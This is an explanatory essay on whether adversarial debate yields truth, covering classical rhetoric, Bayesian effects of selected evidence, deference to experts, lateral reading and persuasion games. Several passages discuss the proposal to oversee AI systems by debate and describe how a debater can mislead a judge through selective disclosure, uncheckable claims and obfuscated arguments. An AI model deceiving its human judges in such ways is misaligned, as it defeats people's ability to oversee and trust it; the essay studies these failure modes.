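# Can debate be trusted to reach the truth when the arguments are built by an adversary?

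## What does it mean for argument to reach the truth, and what does an adversary change?

In adversarial debate, opposed parties argue for different answers to a question and a third party decides between them. Trials in common-law countries work this way, as did the disputations of medieval universities and the Roman Catholic procedure for making a saint, in which an official known as the devil's advocate argued against the candidate. More recently, researchers have proposed that people supervise highly capable AI systems by having two of them argue before a human. The judge is the person or system that decides, including a juror. A debater is a person or system that argues for an answer and gains when the judge accepts it.

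Debate is meant to expose mistakes by having two sides attack each other's arguments, so that the better answer survives. But a debater gains from being believed whether or not their answer is right, so they have a reason to look for whatever argument wins.

Litigation over silicone breast implants put American jurors in this position. According to LSU Law's *Evaluating Expert Witnesses*, the plaintiffs' experts held that silicone causes autoimmune disease and that women with implants have a high rate of it. The defence's experts held that these women have no more autoimmune disease than a control group. Jury selection had excluded anyone with special knowledge of epidemiology or autoimmune disease, and billions of dollars depended on the answer.

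A juror in such a case cannot repeat the studies and may not understand them. The American judge Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that a court calls experts because jurors are not competent in the subject, then asks those same jurors to choose between the experts. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* examines the sceptical view that non-experts can never justifiably decide which of two conflicting experts is right. But the juror can draw on two people who know the subject, each with an interest in showing that the other is wrong.

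### Dialectic and rhetoric

Greek philosophers distinguished dialectic from rhetoric. Dialectic is argument by question and answer that aims at truth, or at least at finding out whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Rhetoric is the art of persuading an audience. Plato made the classic attack on rhetoric in *Gorgias*, a dialogue of about 380 BC in which Socrates questions a celebrated teacher of public speaking.

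Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that people who have learned something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded, but that only belief can be false. He concludes that one kind of persuasion produces knowledge and another produces only belief. A speaker in a law court, he argues, produces only belief, because nobody could teach so many people such important matters in a short time. This limit has more to do with the time available and the size of the audience than with honesty, so even a perfectly truthful speaker would face it.

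Gorgias claims that a rhetorician would beat a physician in a contest before an assembly for the post of state physician. Socrates replies that this would happen only before people ignorant of medicine, so the ignorant man persuades the ignorant better than the man who knows. In a harsher example, Socrates later says that a physician would starve if he competed with a cook over which foods are good, with children as judges. Even if the children heard both sides in full, they would choose wrongly, because they judge by taste and the question is about health.

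In another of Gorgias's stories, however, rhetoric helped a sound conclusion prevail. He used to visit patients with his brother Herodicus, a physician, and persuade them to accept treatment they had refused from the doctor. But the medical knowledge was his brother's, and Gorgias only obtained the patients' consent.

Socrates offers a different model when he tells Gorgias that he is as ready to be refuted as to refute, and that being refuted is the greater gain because it rids him of a false opinion. A debater whose reward depends on the verdict cannot take that attitude without risking the reward. Socrates also insists on short answers, which let the other person accept or reject one step at a time. Even so, he shows only that Gorgias has contradicted himself, by holding both that a rhetorician may misuse his art and that a rhetorician, who must know what justice is, will never act unjustly.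 At least one of these claims must be false, but the contradiction does not show which. Polus, another guest, objects that Gorgias conceded the point about justice only out of shame.

Aristotle was more hopeful. In *Rhetoric*, he held that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites because they are almost always easier to prove and believe. If judges decide wrongly, he thought, the blame falls on the speakers who defended the truth badly. His claim assumes that the truth has a competent advocate, which is why he wanted people to learn to argue both sides of a question. They would then see the facts more clearly and could refute an opponent who argued unfairly.

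His claim is limited in two ways. He based it on a natural instinct for truth, which he thought people had enough of, and he took rhetoric to deal with matters of general knowledge that belong to no particular science. The effects of silicone on the immune system are well outside general knowledge. He also thought judges were easily swayed. Jurors who decide other people's affairs may "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them", and he compared stirring a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He therefore approved of courts, such as the Areopagus in Athens, that forbade speakers to stray from the point.

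According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Plato often presents dialectic as a method for discovering truth, whereas Aristotle limited it to examining particular claims and testing whether a set of propositions is consistent. He regarded this as different from proving any of them. The entry also suggests that Aristotle doubted whether a hostile courtroom suits teaching. A learner has to assume that the teacher will not deceive her, which a juror cannot assume about either side.

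John Stuart Mill's defence of open dispute, in *On Liberty* (1859), rests on a lower opinion of human judgment. Mill wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. But they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and they need discussion because few facts can be understood without explanation. Mill dismissed as sentimentality the idea that truth has an inherent power to prevail against prison and the stake. He thought its real advantage is that people in later ages tend to rediscover a true opinion after persecutors have stamped it out, until it reappears at a favourable time. Mill was writing about persecution, not a fair hearing, so he does not directly contradict Aristotle. But this advantage may take centuries to have an effect, so it is little help to a jury that must decide within weeks.

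Mill's account fits the way a trial leaves the decision to someone other than the debaters, since he thought that a clash of opinions benefits the calm bystander but often hardens the partisans. It fits badly with a verdict that simply picks a winner. Mill thought that in the most common case, two conflicting doctrines are each partly true, and picking one then discards the true part of the other.

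### Debate as a process and not a source

Plato, Aristotle and Mill disagree about how readily truth prevails, but all three leave room for what can be called the process view. On this view, debate is a way of approaching truth, not a source of it. Information about the world comes from observation, from the testimony of observers, and from computation, which here includes working out a proof. Debate can bring out what one party already knows, draw consequences from it, and expose errors. Mill came close to this view when he defended "negative logic", criticism that finds weaknesses in a theory without establishing anything in its place. He called it a poor final result but a valuable means to knowledge.

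*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the limiting case, in which two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads because nobody ever reveals the coin. The implant trials also depended on evidence from outside the argument. If nobody had counted cases of autoimmune disease among women with and without implants, no exchange between experts could have supplied the count.

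Debate can prompt people to draw new conclusions and gather new evidence. A good question may lead a witness to a conclusion that nobody in the room had drawn before, although it follows from things the participants knew. The prospect of an opponent also makes people look harder. Mill recalls that Cicero, the Roman advocate, studied his adversary's case at least as intensely as his own. A company that expects to face a hostile expert may even pay for a new study, although the study's result comes from measurement. These benefits make the distinction between process and source less clear, but the process view still implies a practical limit. Except by luck, a verdict will be no better than what the debaters can find and what the judge can recognise.

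### What an adversary does to an argument

An argument is adversarially constructed when someone selects or builds it because it persuades the judge, whether or not its conclusion is true. Someone can do this without lying, as when a lawyer interviews ten experts and hires the one whose sincere opinion suits the client. Mill observed that people constantly suppress facts and misrepresent the opposite opinion in perfect good faith, which is why he thought the law could do little about it.

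The simplest way for an adversary to mislead a judge is to present only the favourable facts, so that true statements create a false impression. Irving and colleagues built a small model of this with pictures of handwritten digits. A debater could not lie about any pixel but could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal. An expert in an implant case could do the same by describing many women who fell ill after surgery and leaving out how many women without implants also fell ill.

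A debater can also exploit the time limit by asserting something that nobody can check before the judge must decide, such as the content of unpublished data or the usual practice in a distant laboratory. The assertion may be plainly false, and a month of enquiries might prove it so, but the judge will have decided by then. Plato's remark about teaching a crowd in a short time applies here, as does Aristotle's observation that legislators deliberate at length while courts decide at short notice.

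A debater can also structure an argument so that its error is hard to find. Suppose an argument has two hundred steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. The argument fails to prove its conclusion, but a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the false one 95 per cent of the time. Aristotle warned that popular audiences cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. Irving and colleagues consider a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the debaters would have to narrow their dispute to a single inference simple enough for a human to check. Narrowing works if the honest debater knows where the error is, but it does not help with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

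### How much a convincing argument proves

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of selection an exact form. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last bracket is the odds before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio. For someone judging a debate, this ratio is how many times as likely they are to meet an argument this convincing if the claim is true than if it is false.

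Some invented numbers illustrate the implant case. The juror starts at even odds. A study finds a link 80 per cent of the time if a link exists, and 5 per cent of the time, by chance, if none exists. If someone picks one study without looking at its result, and it found a link, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 5 = 16. The juror's odds rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent.

Now suppose that there are twenty independent studies and that the plaintiffs' expert presents one that found a link, if any did. If the link is real, at least one study almost certainly found it. If it is not, the probability that at least one found a link by chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 / 0.64, roughly 1.6, and the juror's confidence should rise only to about 61 per cent. The study itself may be identical in the two cases, but a juror who does not know how the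 expert chose it will treat a ratio of 1.6 as if it were 16. If a debater can produce an equally convincing argument whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is exactly 1, and the argument should not change the juror's confidence at all.

An opposing expert can repair much of this damage by producing the remaining studies. About nineteen of the twenty will have found no link if none exists, compared with only about four if one does. The studies already contained this information, and the opponent's role is to show it to the juror.

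### Four conditions for correcting an error

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. The claim is a narrower version of Aristotle's belief that truth has a natural advantage, and it depends on several requirements that can fail separately. The division into four below is this report's own, made to organize the evidence.

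1. **Someone has a reason to expose the error.** In a trial the opposing party usually does. If both debaters would gain from the same mistake, perhaps neither will mention it.

2. **That party can find the error.** A motive does not supply knowledge. The defence's expert has to know that the missing studies exist, or have the means to search for them, and has to be able to follow the other side's reasoning to the point where it fails.

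3. **That party can show the error in the space allowed.** The debate protocol, meaning the rules that set who speaks, what they may challenge and how someone wins, matters most here. One false sentence may need several pages of reply, and a strict limit on length then favours whoever made the false statement.

4. **The judge recognises the error.** She also has to tell a real flaw from an alleged one, since the dishonest side will claim to have found flaws too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors to see defects in research. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, varied the quality of the methods behind a defence expert's testimony. The prosecution had no expert, a standard one, or one who addressed those methods directly.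 An opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of sensitising them to the flaws. General doubt of that kind does not help a juror to tell good testimony from bad, although these jurors worked from a written transcript, and people who watch experts testify in person may respond differently.

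## Is it hopeless to judge claims unaided when others choose the arguments?

A juror in the implant trials at least hears both sides, while someone who meets an argument in a book, an advertisement or a conversation usually hears only the side that wants to convince her. Some writers conclude that she should often not change her mind in response to such arguments when they concern a field she does not know.

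### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer of the blog Slate Star Codex, makes this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. Psychologists call it learned helplessness when an animal stops trying to escape because earlier attempts failed. Alexander applies the phrase to people who stop evaluating arguments in a field because they know they do it badly.

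When Scott Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he could not understand how he had ever believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals persuaded him just as completely, as did several further rounds. He broke this cycle by reading other fringe historians. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories were incompatible. They traced the story of Noah's flood variously to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and waves from a meteor strike. At most one of these explanations can be right, so at least three arguments that looked nearly conclusive had led to false conclusions.

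Alexander had learned that arguments about ancient history convinced him about as often when their conclusions were false as when they were true, a likelihood ratio of 1. He infers that he should ignore how convincing such arguments sound and keep his prior, the probability he gave the claim before he heard them. In practice, he accepts what professors of archaeology believe.

He says that if someone insists on presenting a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that it is right. This goes further than the arithmetic allows, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a prior of 10 per cent at 10 per cent. A person with that prior should still want to know the result of a good excavation.

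Alexander also limits the claim. He mostly trusts his own reasoning, and distrusts it mainly on subjects that are notorious for deceptive arguments and that he knows little about. He thinks people with less education need to distrust arguments on more subjects, since a politician or a swindler could otherwise talk them into anything. But he is glad that a few people never learn this distrust, because only they can find out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

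### What sixty attempts do to the likelihood ratio

Alexander found that he was a poor judge of ancient history. A good judge can become just as unreliable if an adversary is persistent enough. Suppose a true claim yields a convincing argument with probability 0.95, and a single attempt to argue for a false claim convinces with probability 0.05. If only one attempt was made, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A judge who first gave the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 19 to 9, about 68 per cent.

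Now suppose that an adversary makes 60 independent attempts and shows the reader only one that works. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.954. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.954, just under 1, so the reader should keep her estimate at 10 per cent. Her judgment is as good as before, since she would still reject nineteen out of twenty bad arguments if she saw them all.

| Attempts behind a false claim | Chance that at least one convinces | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
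|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 68% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.2 | 32% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 1.0 | 10% |

The adversary has to hide the failed attempts. If the reader saw all sixty and only about three convinced her, she could take the failures into account when judging the claim. A law firm can keep its failures private by rehearsing before a mock jury, and an advertiser can do so by trying out slogans on a test audience. The search can also happen without anyone planning it. Sixty authors may each write one sincere book, and readers then recommend to their friends the one that convinced them. The number of attempts can also depend on the reader's own reputation. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Alexander's essay, also titled *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one participant remarks that a person known to be persuadable attracts unsavoury characters.

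Some false claims may have no convincing argument, because every argument for them conflicts with a fact the reader knows. The assumption that attempts are independent ignores this possibility, and so implies that an adversary who tries enough times can make any claim convincing. Suppose half of all false claims have no convincing argument, and that for the other half each attempt works with probability 0.10. A single attempt still succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average, but sixty attempts now succeed only about half the time, and further attempts barely help. The ratio stays near 1.9, and a 10 per cent prior rises to about 17 per cent.

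Dependence between attempts can also favour the adversary. An adversary who sees where each attempt fails can fix the weak passage before the next one, and may need far fewer than sixty attempts. How often this happens depends on the persuader and the audience, and recent experiments have begun to measure it for AI systems.

The figure of 0.05 matters at least as much as the number of attempts. If the reader knows the subject well enough that only one false argument in a thousand convinces her, sixty attempts give the adversary a 6 per cent chance of success, and a convincing argument should still raise her 10 per cent prior to about 64 per cent. The adversary would need roughly three thousand attempts for a 95 per cent chance. So the calculation supports ignoring arguments only on subjects the reader knows little about, which is the restriction Alexander makes.

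### Judging the speaker's choice of facts

Adversaries select facts as well as whole arguments. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer simply adds up the signs he mentions, he can make her believe anything, as long as he has enough signs to choose from.

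Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has learned both the fact about the stamp and that this speaker chose to mention it. She has to ask how probable that choice was if the box holds a diamond, and how probable it was if the box does not. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two times in three. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker picked which tosses to report, as three possible rules show.

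If the speaker chose those three tosses before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If he is reporting every head that occurred, the other seven tosses were tails, so the odds fall to 1 to 16 and the probability to 6 per cent. If he wanted to make the coin look biased towards heads, and would have named three heads at random whenever there were at least three, the report is only weak evidence. A coin that favours heads produces at least three heads 99.7 per cent of the time and a coin that favours tails does so 70 per cent of the time, so the probability rises only from 50 to 59 per cent.

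The same three true sentences therefore justify an answer of 6, 59 or 89 per cent, depending on the speaker's rule for choosing them. A reader who knows the rule can recover the right answer without seeing any more tosses. Usually she does not know it and has to guess it from the speaker's interests and what he could have found.

She can also learn from where he stops. In a comment under his own post, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's belief should move while the arguer talks. It starts at 50 per cent and rises with each point, because each one rules out the possibility that he had fewer. When he says "therefore" and finishes, it drops sharply, because he evidently has nothing more. For example, a prosecutor might offer only that the accused once got into a fight at school. The fight is very slight evidence of guilt, but a jury that expected witnesses or fingerprints should now think guilt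 less likely than before. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the point statistically, treating arguments as measurements scattered around the true strength of a case. Someone arguing against the case will pick the lowest measurements he can find. If even these fall only slightly below the listener's current estimate, the ones he left out are probably higher, and she can reasonably raise her estimate, even though this may look like stubbornness.

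Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse, since anyone who dislikes a conclusion can say that someone selected the evidence for it. A partisan probably already knows the best arguments for her own side, so she has no reason to assume that more evidence for it has been left out, and the evidence against it still counts. Suspicion is better justified when someone hears a subject discussed for the first time and from one side only. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers with opposed interests are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but much less good when it has many sides.

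### Why those who know the arguments tend to believe them

A newcomer who doubts an unusual claim often hears that nearly everyone who has studied the arguments accepts them. Philip Trammell, an economist, has explained how this can happen even when the claim is false. People who find the first round of arguments weak lose interest, while those who find it strong go on to the second round, where the same thing happens. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the later arguments are believers, because the doubters left before learning them.

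Suppose a case has five steps, everyone has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each step, and people stop at the first step they reject. Of 1,000 people who begin, 410 hear the fifth step and 328 accept it. So four out of five of those who heard the whole case believe it, although two-thirds of the original thousand do not. The believers will feel very secure, because whichever step a sceptic rejects, most people who have considered it think she is wrong. These figures don't show whether the claim is true, since an unsound argument that seemed as plausible at each step as a sound one would produce as many believers.

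A similar effect makes fringe theories look stronger in conversation than they are. A participant in the LessWrong discussion admits he has never looked up the evidence for plate tectonics, while someone who believes the Earth is shrinking probably has, to attack it. The participant would have a good chance of losing an argument with that person, despite being right. Unorthodox positions with weak arguments also attract few sensible defenders, so the ones people encounter tend to be better argued than most.

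### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl thinks that people should sometimes be closed-minded towards an argument, even about controversial matters such as vaccination or who shot President Kennedy. He means that they should be unwilling to become less sure that its conclusion is false, even after spending time with the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He defends this view in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, which he summarises in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024).

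Fantl first claims that people can still know something when they cannot answer an argument against it. Few people can say exactly what is wrong with Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, yet everyone knows that things move. Fantl also argues that people should act on what they know. If someone knows that a conclusion is false, she knows that the argument for it is misleading, and this is normally a decisive reason not to let it change her mind.

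Fantl also thinks that in some situations an amateur is safer than an expert. An expert who cannot find a flaw in an argument has learned something surprising, because she usually finds flaws, whereas an amateur's failure is unsurprising because plenty of bad arguments in the field would look flawless to him. The more often a person misses the flaws in bad arguments, the less his failure to find one counts in an argument's favor. This is Alexander's point about the likelihood ratio, with the emphasis on ignorance.

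A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this reasoning applies equally to the amateur's original belief. If flawless-looking arguments about the climate are easy to find and he cannot assess them, then the arguments that first convinced him were no better. The reviewer thinks that knowing what the experts think is what protects him. He can dismiss an ingenious attack on the law of non-contradiction, the principle that a statement and its denial are never both true, because he has good reason to believe that most expert logicians reject the attack. If he had no idea what they thought, his knowledge would look less secure. The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who agree until both meet an argument they cannot fault. On Fantl's account, the expert may lose her knowledge while the novice keeps his, which seems absurd.

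Fantl accepts part of this. An amateur who learns that the expert could not find a flaw has new evidence and may no longer know what he knew before. But if the argument is the only evidence against the amateur's belief, Fantl sees no reason why it must outweigh the support the belief already had. Ordinary people have excellent support for many beliefs outside their competence, such as that the Earth goes round the sun. Fantl also concedes that his principle is complete advice only for someone who can tell whether she knows something, and that his book offers little help in telling. Someone who wrongly thinks she knows will use the principle to ignore arguments that should have corrected her. The principle also does not help a juror in the implant trials, who does not know whether silicone causes disease and has to decide anyway.

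### Leaving the question to experts

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) offers a more radical defence of the reviewer's reliance on experts. He compares three ways an ordinary person might approach a public controversy. She can adopt the view of most experts (which he calls Credulity), suspend judgment (Skepticism), or assess the evidence and arguments herself, giving no weight to anyone's authority (Critical Thinking). Textbooks recommend Critical Thinking, but Huemer thinks it is usually the worst of the three for gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

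Huemer compares the choice between trusting experts and thinking a question through oneself to a choice between two instruments, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Nobody who could use only one would pick the worse, even if it were her own eyes. Where experts agree, he argues, a person who thinks the question through either reaches their conclusion and gains nothing, or reaches a different one and is probably mistaken. Where experts disagree, the question is evidently hard enough that well-informed people get it wrong, and she has no reason to expect to do better. Suppose an undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking reports, after careful study, that moral statements are neither true nor false. Hardly any professor would adopt the view on that basis. Huemer asks why the student's method should convince the student if it is too unreliable to convince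 the professor.

An obvious compromise is for the reader to combine her own judgment with an expert's. If the two err independently and she starts at even odds, she should be 86 per cent confident when they agree, and 73 per cent confident in the expert's answer when they disagree. Her own judgment never changes which answer she should pick, but it does affect how sure she should be. Huemer replies that with many experts to consult, her impression would carry very little weight, and that people give their own impressions too much. The first point depends on the experts reaching their views independently, and the second is a claim about psychology that he does not test.

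Huemer makes an exception for personal decisions that no expert has discussed, which people have to think through themselves. A lay person may also do better on her own if she has good grounds to believe that the experts have not seriously tried to apply the methods of critical thinking, perhaps because of bias. The mere possibility that they are biased is not enough, since she might be biased too. Other philosophers reply that Huemer describes critical thinking too narrowly, because relying on experts sensibly involves judging which of them to rely on. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer measures the value of critical thinking only by its reliability, and ties that value instead to a person's forming and using a critical identity.

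Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, had already argued that trust of this kind is rational and unavoidable. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, though he doesn't have the evidence for either. He does have good reason to think that somebody else has it. Experts are in the same position. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. A person who relied only on evidence she had examined would have fewer and cruder beliefs. In terms of the process view, the information exists, but other people have it, and for most purposes we can get it only by taking their word.

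### What refusal costs

A reader who refuses to be persuaded by arguments also misses true claims. Take 1,000 unusual claims, of which 100 are true, and use the same probabilities as before. If each false claim gets one attempt at a convincing argument, a reader who believes whatever convinces her will accept 95 truths and 45 falsehoods. With sixty attempts per false claim, she will accept the same 95 truths but about 859 falsehoods. Refusing to be persuaded would make her miss the 95 truths in either case, but would spare her far more falsehoods in the second. Refusal therefore makes more sense where many people are trying to deceive her. It suits a pensioner answering a salesman better than a medical student reading a textbook.

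Society also loses when everyone refuses to be persuaded. New discoveries start out as unusual claims, and somebody has to follow the argument for a claim before it can become the accepted view. In medicine, Alexander writes, doctors decline to act on exciting new results, many of which turn out to be wrong, until repeated studies have confirmed them and specialised bodies have sifted the evidence. Individual doctors can be stubborn because other people have the job of being persuadable under controlled conditions.

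Deference can fail badly too. In a comment on Alexander's essay, a law student discusses *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. The student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, without giving reasons, and the student wonders whether his Catholicism explains it. A citizen who trusted eminent scientists and judges would have been wrong, and so would one who followed the best arguments available. Someone with a fixed moral objection would have been right, even with no reply to the arguments. This is only one case, and people remember stubborn minorities who turned out to be right more readily than those who turned out to be wrong.

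A person also needs some judgment to know where to distrust her judgment. Alexander's own method is a partial answer. A reader can look up the best cases for several incompatible theories in a field, or for a theory she knows on independent grounds to be false, and see how many convince her. If most do, her sense of what is convincing is worth little in that field. This gives her a rough estimate of how often arguments for false theories convince her, but the sample has to resemble the arguments she will actually meet, because resisting clumsy arguments does not show that she can resist a professional's.

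### Choosing between experts

Someone who defers to experts on silicone still has to decide which experts to trust, and each side in the trials had its own. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a lay person can make this choice and identifies five kinds of evidence she might use.

A novice who listens to experts argue may not understand their arguments, but Goldman suggests that she can sometimes see who answers the other's objections and who keeps ignoring them. He is wary of treating a quick, smooth reply as a sign of knowledge, since a speaker can acquire that skill by practice. This cue is the most dangerous one for someone facing an adversary, because the adversary has practiced exactly that skill.

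She can ask what other experts think. Goldman warns against simply counting how many experts agree. Suppose two experts are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they reached their opinions separately, their agreement raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 16. If one is a disciple who would repeat whatever the other said, the ratio stays at 4. An adversary can therefore easily create an impression of consensus by adding spokesmen. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless as additional evidence. For example, a disciple's careful choice of teacher could be some evidence that the teacher is good.

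Credentials are a third kind of evidence, since a degree or a professional licence records the judgment of other people in the field. A fourth is interests and biases. In a trial, this evidence often cancels out because both sides pay their witnesses, but it can matter a lot when a reader discovers that a company financed one side of a dispute.

Goldman puts most hope in experts' track records. A lay person can sometimes check whether an expert has been right in the past, because some statements that only a specialist could make become easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse at a certain place on a certain day, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. The method also works for weather forecasters and car mechanics, but it works less well for claims about the causes of autoimmune disease, which can't be settled on any single day.

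Critics of this approach think the cues still presuppose too much, because deciding whether a credential is relevant, or whether two research groups are independent, can itself take knowledge of the field. A lay person who looks deeply into such questions may make the same mistakes as one who judges the science directly. The cues are more useful for spotting obvious cases, such as a spokesman with no training in the subject, than for choosing between two qualified professors.

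### Leaving the page to check the source

Online, a reader can often look up these cues in a minute. The reader opens new tabs and finds out what others say about the organisation behind a website, instead of studying the site closely to judge whether it is trustworthy. Researchers call this lateral reading.

The term comes from work that Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew reported in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). They watched 45 people evaluate live websites: 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small breakaway group. Both sites looked professional. The fact checkers left them almost at once, searched for both organisations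 and preferred the Academy. Most of the undergraduates preferred the College, and many of the historians hesitated. Historians and students tended to stay on the page, where logos, references and domain names impressed them. The fact checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

Historians evaluate sources for a living, so intelligence and careful reading were evidently not enough. Careful reading may even have hurt, because the page contained only what its owners chose to include. But the groups were small and differed in many ways besides their reading habits, and the study could not show whether teaching the habit would help other people.

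Wineburg, Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues tested that in *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (2022). Teachers in one urban school district gave six 50-minute lessons on the fact checkers' methods in a compulsory government course. Students in these classes and in matched classes without the lessons, 499 in all, took a test of online reasoning before and after. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. However, the researchers did not assign students at random, and the test measured how well students judged sources, which is only part of finding out whether a particular claim is true.

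A set of experiments on that second question found the opposite. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to rate recent news articles as true or false, and encouraged some of them to search online first. In the first of five experiments, searching made people 19 per cent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The effect also appeared with articles several months old, when fact checkers had had time to respond. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but not consistently in true stories from mainstream ones.

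The researchers used a browser extension to record what some participants saw. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. A false story often uses a distinctive phrase that reliable outlets never use, so someone who searches for its headline mostly finds other sites repeating the story. Several websites making the same claim look like independent confirmation, although they may all have copied it from one place, as with Goldman's disciple.

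The two lines of research are compatible because they concern different searches. Wineburg's fact checkers asked who was behind a site and chose carefully which results to open. Aslett's participants had to verify an article and had no training in doing so. The writer of a false story can influence a search for the story's own words more easily than a search for its publisher, although a determined organisation can also plant favourable material about itself. Neither search helps much with a claim so new or obscure that nobody independent has written about it or its source.

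## When does competition between self-interested advocates bring out the truth?

Checking a source works only if someone independent has looked into the matter, but often the only people who know the facts have a stake in the decision. Most economic models of this situation assume verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed one informed seller facing a buyer, which economists call a persuasion game. *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008) uses such games to study what sellers hold back and how rational buyers respond.

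### How silence gives a seller away

Suppose a dealer is selling a used tractor that an inspector has graded from 1 to 5. All five grades are equally common. The tractor is worth $10,000 times its grade, and a buyer pays whatever he expects it to be worth. The dealer has the inspector's certificate, which she can withhold but cannot alter.

If no dealer showed a certificate, buyers would pay $30,000, the value of an average tractor. A dealer whose tractor is a 4 or a 5 does better by showing its certificate. Once those dealers do, a missing certificate means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, worth $20,000 on average, so dealers with a 3 show theirs too. The average among the remaining dealers then falls to $15,000, so dealers with a 2 also show theirs. Only grade 1 is left, so a buyer who sees no certificate should offer $10,000. Vague statements can be treated the same way. If a dealer proves only that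 the tractor is "at least a 3", the buyer should assume that it is exactly a 3, because a dealer with a better one would have said so.

This buyer learns the truth from a single self-interested party. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. The buyer has to know that certificates exist, that this dealer has one, and that she wants a high price. He also has to draw the right conclusion if she stays silent.

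Many buyers would not. A naive buyer who sees no certificate thinks he has learned nothing and pays $30,000, so dealers whose tractors are graded 1 or 2 keep quiet and overcharge him. Suppose a rival dealer also has a copy of the certificate and gains if the buyer thinks less of the tractor. The first dealer shows the certificate if the grade is 4 or 5, and the rival shows it if the grade is 1 or 2. If neither shows it, the grade is 3, which is what the naive buyer already assumes. He pays the right price every time without reasoning about the dealers' motives, because whenever he is wrong, one of them gains by correcting him.

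Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to lead an unsophisticated or badly informed judge to the truth, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The number of parties matters less. If the certificate revealed a defect in every tractor of that model, and all the dealers in town sold that model, a naive buyer could visit ten dealers without hearing about the defect.

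### When nobody can prove what they say

Without the certificate, the dealer can claim a 5 and the rival a 1, whatever the grade. The buyer hears the same two claims in every case, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and he should still expect a 3. Opposed interests do not help here because neither party can prove its claim.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied speakers who can prove only some of what they claim. They looked for rules of inference that lead a judge to the truth even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that surprisingly little proof is needed if the judge knows that the speakers' preferences conflict.

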